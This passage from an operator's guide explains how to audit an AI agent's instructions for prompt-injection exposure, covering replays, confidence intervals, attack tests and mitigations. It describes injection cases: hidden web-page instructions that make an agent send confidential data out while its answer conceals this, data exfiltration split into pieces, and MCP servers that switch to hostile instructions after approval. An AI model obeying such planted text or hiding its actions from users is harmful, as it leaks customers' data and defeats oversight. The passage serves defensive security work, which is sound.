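Detailed logs can themselves expose customer data. A support agent's tool calls may contain customers' names, addresses and payment problems, and copying these into a monitoring system gives more people access to them. OpenTelemetry recommends leaving instructions, inputs and outputs out of logs by default. If a company needs them in production and the data are sensitive, OpenTelemetry suggests storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the log.

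The audit can also collect less data. To count traffic, the support company needs the tool's name, the program, the destination and a session number, but not the customer's question. To find out who wrote a documentation page, it can log the page's address and version and look up the author in the server's edit history. During replays, it can replace customers' details with invented ones and record everything.

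### Step 3: Replay the same tasks without one instruction

A log shows how often the agent opens the documentation, but not how often it would have done so without being instructed to. To measure the difference, the operator takes a sample of past tasks and runs each one twice in a sandbox, once with the full prompt and once with one instruction removed. The model, tools, tool order and documentation stay the same. Tools that would make changes, such as one that issues refunds, return a realistic response without doing anything.

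Gloaguen and colleagues made this kind of comparison with entire context files, whereas an audit would test a single line of the instructions. It could also include a third version with a narrower instruction, such as one that mentions the documentation only for technical questions. Runs of the different versions should alternate over the same few days, in case the vendor updates the model partway through.

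Suppose the support company replays 40 tasks. With the instruction, the agent makes 60 documentation calls, or 1.5 per task. Without it, the agent makes four, or 0.1 per task. The company subtracts one count from the other for each task (these results are invented):

| Extra documentation calls with the instruction | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 |

The average difference is 1.4 calls, and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.74. Dividing 0.74 by the square root of 40 gives a standard error of about 0.12. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the average, from 1.16 to 1.64 calls. Even if the differences were twice as spread out, the interval would run from about 0.9 to 1.9, so 40 tasks are plenty to show that the instruction shifts traffic.

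They aren't enough to show whether the instruction makes the agent safer overall, which also depends on how many web searches it prevents. Suppose searches fall by 0.3 per task, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The interval for that reduction is 0.08 to 0.52. If documentation calls rise by exactly 1.4 per task, the agent makes between just under three and about 18 new documentation calls for each search it avoids. Hostile text would have to be rarer in the documentation than in search results by the same factor for the agent's overall exposure to stay the same. Estimating the reduction in searches to within 0.05 would take about 750 tasks.

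### What to do with repeated runs

A model may make different choices each time it does the same task, so an operator may want to run each task several times. But runs of the same task aren't independent. If the operator runs a customer's question about an obscure feature five times, the agent will probably open the documentation every time, and the last four runs will add little new information.

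*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired comparisons and for clustered results like these. A simple approach is to average each task's runs separately for each version of the prompt, then subtract one average from the other. With 40 tasks, this gives 40 differences, however many times the agent ran each task.

The value of repetition depends on why the results vary. If *B* is the variance in the true differences between tasks, *W* is the variance from chance within a task, *n* is the number of tasks and *m* is the number of runs per task, then:

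variance of the average = (*B* + *W*/*m*) / *n*

More runs reduce only the *W* part of the variance, while more tasks reduce both parts. The table assumes that each part accounts for half of the variance in the documentation example.

| Design | Paired runs | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, one run each | 40 | ±0.24 calls |
| 40 tasks, five runs each | 200 | ±0.18 calls |
| 200 tasks, one run each | 200 | ±0.10 calls |

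Treating five runs of 40 tasks as 200 separate tasks gives a margin of about ±0.10 instead of the correct ±0.18.

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) found a similar gap in real results. Its agents attempted each of 15 tasks five times, and intervals that treated every run as independent were typically about 1.5 times too narrow, so the 75 runs held about as much information as 33 independent ones.

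The study used a cluster bootstrap, which also suits uneven data, such as a few tasks with dozens of calls. A computer draws tasks at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the runs of each task drawn. It calculates the average, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) resampled individual runs of coding agents, so its intervals apply only to the fixed data on which it evaluated them. *K-Bench* (2026) used 178 tasks based on real requests to scientific agents but ran each model only once per task. It could compare models across many tasks but, as it acknowledges, couldn't separate a model's ability from variation between runs. A reasonable compromise for an operator is to run most tasks once and repeat a few to see how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs.

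### How replays differ from live work

Replayed tasks differ from live ones. Customers can't answer the agent's follow-up questions, the documentation copy may be out of date, and a simulated refund tool may never return the errors that send the agent back for more information.

An operator can partly check whether the replay is realistic by running it under the current prompt and comparing the results with recent live logs. If the agent makes 1.5 documentation calls per task in the sandbox but 0.9 in live sessions with similar requests, the replay is missing something that affects the agent's behavior. A match is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the replay without the instruction is also realistic.

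The more direct test is to leave the instruction out of a random half of live sessions. With 200 sessions in each group and the same spread as in the example, the support company would measure the difference to within about 0.11 calls. Some customers would get the outdated answers that led the team to add the instruction, so the company might prefer a short trial limited to low-risk questions.

### A quicker test of tool preference

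Wang, Zhao and colleagues developed AgentProv to detect whether a company that sells access to a model has secretly replaced it with another. Operators could adapt it to test an instruction.

AgentProv gives a model several tools that can do the same job, such as three for creating calendar events, and a request that favours none of them, then records which tool the model chooses. It shuffles the tools each time and gives them descriptions of similar length and structure, which guards against the effects of list position and wording found in other experiments. It also records when the model calls no tool or produces a malformed call.

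The standard test has 20 such choices with 50 answers to each, or 1,000 queries per model. AgentProv compares the two models' shares for every option, squares the differences and adds them up. It then uses a permutation test to check whether the total could be due to chance. It pools the two sets of answers, splits them at random 1,000 times and recalculates the total each time. If the real total is larger than 95% of the random ones, AgentProv reports a difference.

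Wang and colleagues tested 36 models and told them apart in all 630 possible pairs. They found no false differences when they compared each model with itself. A full test cost well under a dollar at typical prices. With only five answers to each of the 20 choices, the test distinguished 66% of the pairs, and tripling the number of choices raised this only to 69%. Repetition is more useful here than in a replay because the test compares two models on a fixed set of choices rather than estimating an average over all of an agent's work.

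To audit an instruction, the operator would use the same model on both sides of the test and add the instruction to one side. Wang and colleagues didn't try this, but they gave five small models either a blank system prompt, a standard sentence about being helpful, or a longer customer service prompt. Only one of the 15 tests showed a difference, when the longer prompt changed the format of one model's tool calls. None of the prompts told the model which tool to use, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a workflow instruction. The test also measures only single choices, so the operator would need a replay to count the extra calls an instruction causes over a whole task.

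### Step 4: Estimate how often outsiders' text appears

Replays are almost useless for measuring how often an agent meets hostile text. In the example, the 40 tasks run with the instruction produced 60 documentation calls. If 1 in 10,000 calls returns hostile text, the chance of seeing any in those 60 calls is about 0.6%. If the company finds none, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at about 5%, which is 500 times the assumed rate.

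To bring that limit down to 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 calls, or 20,000 tasks, with no hostile results. Estimating a rate that low takes even more calls. At that rate, the company would expect about ten hostile results in 100,000 calls, and if it found ten, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 10,000. These figures also assume that the calls are independent. Calls to a sandbox that returns the same few pages thousands of times are not independent, and they provide no information about the other pages or about what someone might write next month.

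It is more practical to split the rate in two:

chance of hostile text = chance that outsiders wrote the text × chance that outsiders' text is hostile

The company can measure the first part from its logs. Suppose it picks 200 sessions, examines one documentation call from each and finds that 12 returned a page with customers' comments. It would estimate that 6% of such calls do so, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5% to 10%. This takes an afternoon, and the company will also learn which pages carry the comments.

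The company usually has to assume a value for the second part. If one in 600 of those results were hostile, the overall rate would be the 1 in 10,000 used in the example. The company can search its pages for known attack phrases, but that won't find an attack with new wording. It should try several values, including one for a successful break-in, and see whether its conclusions change.

### Step 5: Attack the surfaces under the real prompt

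The attack test should cover the busiest surfaces and any where a single successful attack would do serious harm. The testers put hostile text into a copy of the documentation and give the agent an ordinary task. They use the agent's real system prompt, tools and safeguards, but fake customer data and accounts.

Auditors need to watch what the agent does, because its final answer can look normal even when an attack has succeeded. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained hidden instructions to send confidential data to an outside server. The agent contacted the server in 423 of 480 runs, and in 95% of these successful attacks, its answer to the user gave no sign that it had done so. The agent never contacted the server in 120 runs with clean pages, so this traffic was a reliable sign of a successful attack.

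The 88% success rate can't be generalized to other agents, because Lan and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with a minimal system prompt and the confidential data already visible to it. The mismatch between the agent's answers and its actions matters more for an audit. A support company that graded only the answers could give a high score to an agent that was sending customers' records to a stranger.

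Testers also need to look at the whole session rather than one request at a time. When Lan and colleagues used hidden instructions to tell the agent to send the data in several pieces, the first request contained recognisable confidential data in 26% of runs, compared with 97% when the agent sent it all at once.

To find out whether naming a source makes the agent trust it more, the testers should run each attack with and without the workflow instruction, starting both versions just after the agent has received the poisoned page. If both versions start from the customer's question instead, the agent may open the page far more often with the instruction, and the result will combine the effect of more visits with the effect of more trust.

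This comparison needs many more runs than counting tool calls does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 10% to 20%, the testers need about 200 independent attempts under each prompt. For a rise from 10% to 15%, they need about 680. Repeated attempts with the same text on the same task add less information than independent ones, as in the replay.

The testers should also decide beforehand how to count runs in which the agent crashes or gives no usable output. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no usable plan in 229 of 3,240 runs. The paper calculated its results three times, first excluding those runs, then counting them all as resisted attacks, and then counting them all as successful attacks. If 20 of 200 attacks succeed and 12 others produce no usable output, these methods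 give attack success rates of 10.6%, 10% and 16%. When the difference is that large, the operator needs to find out why the runs failed before relying on the result.

### Step 6: Rank by exposure and look for rare disasters

The operator can now fill in the exposure formula for each surface. Suppose the support company's agent also reads suppliers' invoices, but only in one of every 1,000 tasks. Anyone can email an invoice, and a successful attack could redirect a large payment. The table covers 100,000 tasks, with an attack success rate of 10% per hostile call. Harm is measured in units of one average refund, and the figures are again invented.

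| Surface | Calls | Calls with hostile text | Expected hijacks | Harm per hijack | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 150,000 | 15 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Web search | 20,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Supplier invoices | 100 | 2 | 0.2 | 50 | 10.0 |

Invoices account for less than 0.1% of the calls but most of the exposure. An audit that tested only the busiest tools would have missed them. The operator should therefore make a rough version of this table before choosing what to attack in step 5, using a published attack success rate for a similar model if one exists.

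The ranking should give exposure as a range, since some inputs are little better than guesses. If the true rate of hostile text in the documentation is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 calls, the documentation's exposure is between 0.15 and 15, so it could rank last or first. The company would learn more from checking who can edit the documentation than from running another 100 replays.

Tools that take actions need a separate list, ranked by the worst thing each could do. If the agent can delete customers' accounts but never does so in normal work, the logs will contain no calls to that tool, and an operator who ranked tools by traffic might leave it out.

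The operator should repeat the relevant steps whenever the prompt, the model or the tools change. Saving a copy of every instruction and tool description makes changes to the text easy to spot. A change in the model may be harder to spot, particularly if the vendor keeps the same name. AgentProv's test could flag such a change by comparing the model's answers with those from the last audit. At its usual 5% threshold, a weekly test should produce two or three false alarms a year. A real alarm would mean only that the model's tool preferences had changed, so the operator would need to rerun the replay to see where the calls now go.

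## What operators can change after an audit

Suppose the support company's audit finds that one line of the agent's instructions sends it, on nearly every task, to documentation that customers can comment on. The company can change the line, the documentation, the limits on the agent or its list of tools, and each change affects exposure differently.

| Response | What it lowers | Evidence | Main cost |
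|---|---|---|---|
| Reword or remove the instruction | Calls to the named source | Experiments show that instructions shift calls, but not how a rewording affects attacks | The problem the line solved may return |
| Harden the source | The chance that hostile text appears or works | Developers' tests show large reductions on some surfaces | Maintenance, and useful text lost to filters |
| Enforce limits outside the model | Harm per hijack | Mostly reasoning about how the limits work | Slower or blocked legitimate work |
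| Shorten the list of tools | The number of surfaces | One experiment on accuracy, none on attacks | The right tool is sometimes missing |

### Reword or remove the instruction

Removing the line takes almost no effort, but it brings back the outdated answers and the web searches that the line replaced. A narrower line might keep most of the benefit. Suppose 40% of the company's 100,000 tasks are technical, and the new wording sends only those to the documentation first. If the agent handles the other tasks as it did before the line was added, it will make 66,000 documentation calls instead of 150,000, and 38,000 web searches instead of 20,000.

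At the original rates of hostile text, narrowing the line doesn't reduce hijacks. The agent would be hijacked about 2.6 times, compared with 2.5 under the broad line. But if an attacker gets hostile text into 1 of every 1,000 documentation calls, the narrower line cuts the total from 16 hijacks to 8.5. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier examples. Narrowing the line therefore mostly protects against someone corrupting the source.

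The company can also make the target more specific. If an instruction runs a package, naming an exact version prevents the agent from running a later, hostile release. This is a concern with MCP servers. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the American signals intelligence agency, warns that a server can often change what it does after a user has approved it, without asking again. In one demonstration, a malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use.

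A pinned version can't receive security fixes. For example, an operator who had pinned a flawed version of Context7 would have kept the flaw. A pinned program may also fetch live text from elsewhere, which the pin doesn't control.

An operator that keeps its own copy of a supplier's documentation could review each change before the agent reads it. Someone has to keep that copy current, though, or the agent will start giving outdated answers again. For MCP servers, NSA recommends running them locally where possible and listing approved ones in an internal registry.

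### Harden the source that gets the traffic

Documentation can be "read-only" for the agent, which stops a hijacked session from planting text there for later sessions, or for outsiders, which makes hostile text less likely to appear at all. The support company mainly needs to stop outsiders from writing to the documentation its agent reads, and could do much of this by moving customers' comments to pages that the agent doesn't load.

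When an agent's sources mix outsiders' text with other text, an operator can filter by author. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a framework for limiting which capabilities an agent can combine, describes a hypothetical coding agent that reads only material from approved authors. In that example, people review anything the filter blocks by mistake.

Filtering by content is less certain to work. The NSA advises operators to treat all tool output as untrusted, even from tools they have vetted, and to check it for excessive length and forbidden keywords. Attackers can reword their text to get past these checks. A company that writes its own filter shouldn't expect results as good as those Anthropic reports for its products.

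Isolation can limit an attack even when nobody recognises it. In *Safety in building agents*, OpenAI recommends passing only fixed fields between the steps of a workflow, such as a choice from a set list. In the support company's case, a model without tools could read the documentation and return only a product version and one of five refund categories. A hostile page might still cause the wrong choice, but it couldn't pass a sentence to the agent that issues refunds. However, most answers in documentation don't fit into a few fields.

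The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, describes CaMeL, a more flexible design that turns the user's request into code in a restricted language. An interpreter then runs the code, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break the operator's policy. The Forum cautions that strict controls like this may not, on their own, balance security and usefulness well.

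### Enforce limits outside the model

Operators can't rely on written instructions to stop an attack, because the attacker is trying to mislead the model that reads them. Warnings in prompts had little effect in the experiments on tool choice. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states, "Instructions alone are a weak defense." Its example is a coding agent that finds text in a repository with instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The repository's rules should block both changes, and the agent's permissions should let it propose a fix but not merge one.

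Operators need good instructions to prevent honest mistakes, and limits outside the prompt to guard against attacks. In its older guide for agent builders, OpenAI seems to favor instructions, calling clear policies and examples in the prompt the best way to stop an agent from offering a refund it shouldn't. That advice is about misunderstandings, where nobody is trying to defeat the prompt.

OpenAI recommends placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls. In the audit example, hostile invoices were the largest source of exposure. If the support company's payment system sent money only to supplier bank accounts already on file, a hostile invoice couldn't redirect a payment even if it completely misled the model.

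Lists of permitted tools and commands are useful but easy to get wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends an approved list of tools and versions that someone regularly rechecks. Trail of Bits has shown that an agent can use a permitted command to run a forbidden one, so a list of commands also needs a sandbox. The NSA suggests adding an outgoing proxy that allows connections only to specific addresses. This would stop a hijacked agent from sending records to an attacker's server, but not from emailing them if it has an email tool.

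Human approval is best reserved for actions that would be damaging or hard to reverse. The six agencies give system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples, and want operators or designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. OpenAI now advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, so that they don't approve an action just because they recognise the tool's name. Even then, approval is a weak final safeguard, because few testers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command.

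All these limits can interfere with real work. OpenAI warns that if they do so too often, employees may turn to agents that nobody oversees.

### Shorten the list of tools

An operator can remove tools that the agent doesn't need. For example, OWASP, a community project that publishes lists of software security risks, says in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* that an agent that never needs to fetch web addresses shouldn't have a tool for it. Removing a tool eliminates an attack surface only if the agent can't reach that surface another way, such as through a shell.

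Operators can also show the model a different shortlist of tools for each request. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, studied how long that list should be. They used search software to rank 370 tools by relevance to each request. A small program then read down the ranking one tool at a time and learned when to stop.

The program earned a reward only if the right tool was on its list. The reward was log₂(370/*k*), where *k* is the length of the list, minus a small penalty for each extra tool the program examined. Before the penalty, the reward was 8.5 points for a list of one, 6.2 for a list of five and 2.9 for a list of 50. Lengthening the list therefore raised the expected reward only when it made the list sufficiently more likely to include the right tool.

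Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to choose exactly one tool from the list for each of 120 requests:

| | Adaptive list | Always five tools |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 2.2 | 5 |
| Right tool on the list | 76.9% | 84.2% |
| Claude chose it when it was on the list | 93.1% | 87.1% |
| Claude chose it, out of all requests | 71.7% | 73.3% |

The improvement from 87.1% to 93.1% counts only requests for which the right tool was on the list. The shorter lists left it out more often, so Claude did slightly worse overall. The overall drop was larger for the 23 requests where the search software had ranked the right tool second to fifth. Claude chose correctly from 76.8% of the adaptive lists that contained the right tool, compared with 60.9% of the five-tool lists. But only 62.3% of the adaptive lists contained it, so Claude's overall success rate was about 48% with adaptive lists, compared with 61%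 with five-tool lists.

Repantis and colleagues tested accuracy and didn't include any attacks. A shortlist could reduce the number of irrelevant tools an agent calls, but the ranking relies on descriptions that publishers write, so a publisher could probably move up it by including words that users are likely to type. The six agencies advise operators to rewrite tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, which would help here too.

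The tool list also has to match the instructions. If the support company tells its agent to check the documentation first, every list has to include the documentation tool, or the agent may try to call a tool that isn't there. On a list of two or three tools, the documentation tool would probably get an even larger share of the calls.

### How an instruction can break the Rule of Two

Meta's rule is meant for as long as nobody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Until then, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

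- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The rule builds on Willison's trifecta but widens the last condition beyond sending data out to include making any change, so it covers a fraudulent refund as well as a leak.

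Before the support company added its line, a typical billing session involved only B (looking up an account) and C (issuing a refund). The agent now opens the documentation first, and customers' comments on those pages add A, even though the agent has no new tool or permission.

Meta doesn't discuss this case, and its wording is stricter because it covers what an agent *can* do in a session. By that standard, the support agent broke the rule from the start, since all three tools were always available. Before the instruction, the agent rarely combined them, and afterward it did so routinely.

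An instruction can also lead an operator to break the strict version of the rule. Meta's hypothetical coding agent can access sensitive systems (B) and change state (C), and its author filter keeps out untrusted input (A). Suppose a developer tells the agent to consult a public software library's documentation before writing code. The filter blocks the pages, and the developer asks for an exception. Whoever grants it adds A, which gives the agent all three properties.

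Meta allows an agent to switch properties partway through a session. For example, it could read the internet first and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The support company could suspend refunds and email once its agent has read outsiders' text. But if the agent opens the documentation at the start of every task, this rule would suspend refunds in almost every session. It would do so much less often if the instruction to open the documentation covered only technical questions, or if the pages had no comments.

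Following the rule doesn't protect an agent from every risk. Meta notes that an attacker could still cause it to give false information, and that a user might approve a harmful action without reading the request.

### What current guidance asks of operators

Recent official and industry guidance agrees on most of the practical measures. It says much less about the operator's own instructions.

| Publisher | Main requests to operators | Closest point to instructions as a cause |
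|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Least privilege, approved tools, phased deployment, use only for low-risk tasks | Agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often |
| NSA, May 2026 | Local servers, sandboxes, filtered output, detailed logs | A tool's description can steer the agent |
| Frontier Model Forum, June 2026 | Sandboxes, narrow permissions, monitoring, adaptable oversight | "Misaligned instructions" can lead to harmful actions |
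| OpenAI, August 2026 | Inventory of agents, limited authority, tests with hostile text | Operators should ask which untrusted inputs can influence tool selection |

None of these publishers warns that an ordinary workflow instruction can raise exposure by sending more calls to one tool. The Forum mentions misaligned instructions only once and bases a tool's risk on what the tool can access, change and communicate. OpenAI's checklist includes a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment. The support company's instruction would not trigger that review. Adding "changed instructions" to the checklist would be an easy improvement.

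Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes a related problem, in which an agent "working as designed" can still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve. Microsoft attributes this to unclear boundaries, broad permissions and loosely governed tools.

OWASP updated its list of the top ten risks for language model applications in August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. OWASP (2026) based the new edition partly on thousands of real incidents. OWASP has also taken on the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help operators enforce limits while an agent is running.

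OpenAI cites the AI Agent Standards Initiative at NIST, the American standards agency, among efforts to extend older security frameworks to agents. The Forum still recommends NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework for infrastructure, but notes that it dates from 2014 and wasn't designed for today's agents.

### One guarded route or several

Much of this guidance favours sending calls through a few guarded points. OpenAI recommends a registry of approved tools with a gateway in front of them, and the NSA recommends a registry and a proxy. But the six agencies warn against relying on a single security mechanism and advise checking critical facts against several sources.

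An operator can route several sources through one gateway. The operator can then inspect calls in one place without relying on a single publisher for all the text. If the gateway fails, limits on payments and data access still apply.

Consulting several sources protects an agent against false facts but raises its risk of being hijacked. If each source has a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning hostile text, an agent that reads two of them has about a 2 in 10,000 chance of encountering it, and one hostile page can be enough. The support company should therefore save the second source for questions where a wrong answer would do serious harm, and have a model without tools compare the two sources.

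For most tasks, one source that the operator controls is enough. If the source belongs to an outside supplier, an internal copy may be worth maintaining.

Guarding one source well may send attackers to another, as happened with email attachments after Microsoft blocked macros. Suppose the support company closes its documentation to outsiders and eliminates the 15 hijacks per 100,000 tasks that it suffered after the attacker adapted. The attacker turns to old support tickets, which the agent reads in half of its tasks, and gets hostile text into 1 of every 1,000 tickets the agent reads. At the same 10% success rate, tickets now cause 5 hijacks per 100,000 tasks, so the net reduction is 10.

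A refund limit in the payment system would apply whether the hostile text came from the documentation or a ticket. For this reason, an operator should usually limit the harm an attack can do before hardening individual sources. Narrowing the instruction takes little work, so it can be done at the same time. After each change, the operator should count the agent's calls again, because a different tool may now be the busiest one that outsiders can reach.

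### When the author, the owner and the operator differ

OpenAI holds that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. A provider that runs the platform has to secure the service, but the operator still decides what data the agent can reach and when the agent needs approval. The Frontier Model Forum divides the work more widely, among model developers, deployers, tool providers, users and the sites that agents visit, according to what each controls.

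Being responsible for an agent isn't the same as being able to fix the cause of a problem. The operator can usually contain the damage fastest, while someone else has to make the lasting repair:

| Problem | What the operator can do at once | Who can fix the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor's suggested line sends agents to a server that passes on strangers' text | Remove the line or disconnect the server | The server's owner |
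| A copied skill runs a package that doesn't exist | Delete the command | The skill's author, but only in the original |
| A tool's description claims every question on a subject | Rewrite the description or hide the tool | The tool's publisher |
| A reseller adds hidden instructions | Change provider | The reseller |

Context7 shows why both kinds of action matter. Upstash could fix the flaw for all its users at once. Until it did, an operator could have protected its agents by removing the "always use" rule, but only if it had known about the flaw. Vendors that publish such rules could state beside them who can write to the source, so that operators can judge the risk before pasting them.

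A skill's author can't fix a problem as widely as a server's owner can. Correcting the original react-codeshift skill would not have changed the copies in other repositories. Each operator with a copy would have had to find and delete the command in it.

The same gaps can exist within one company. At the support company, the support team writes the line, the documentation team decides who can comment and the finance team sets refund limits. Each could make a reasonable change without realising that it affects the others. The six agencies recommend naming the owner of each risk in company policy, and OpenAI wants every tool and skill to have an owner and a route for review and removal. A line in a system prompt should have these too, along with a date for checking whether the agent still needs it. Before changing the line, its owner should tell the team that guards the source it names, since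 that team may soon receive 15 times as many calls.
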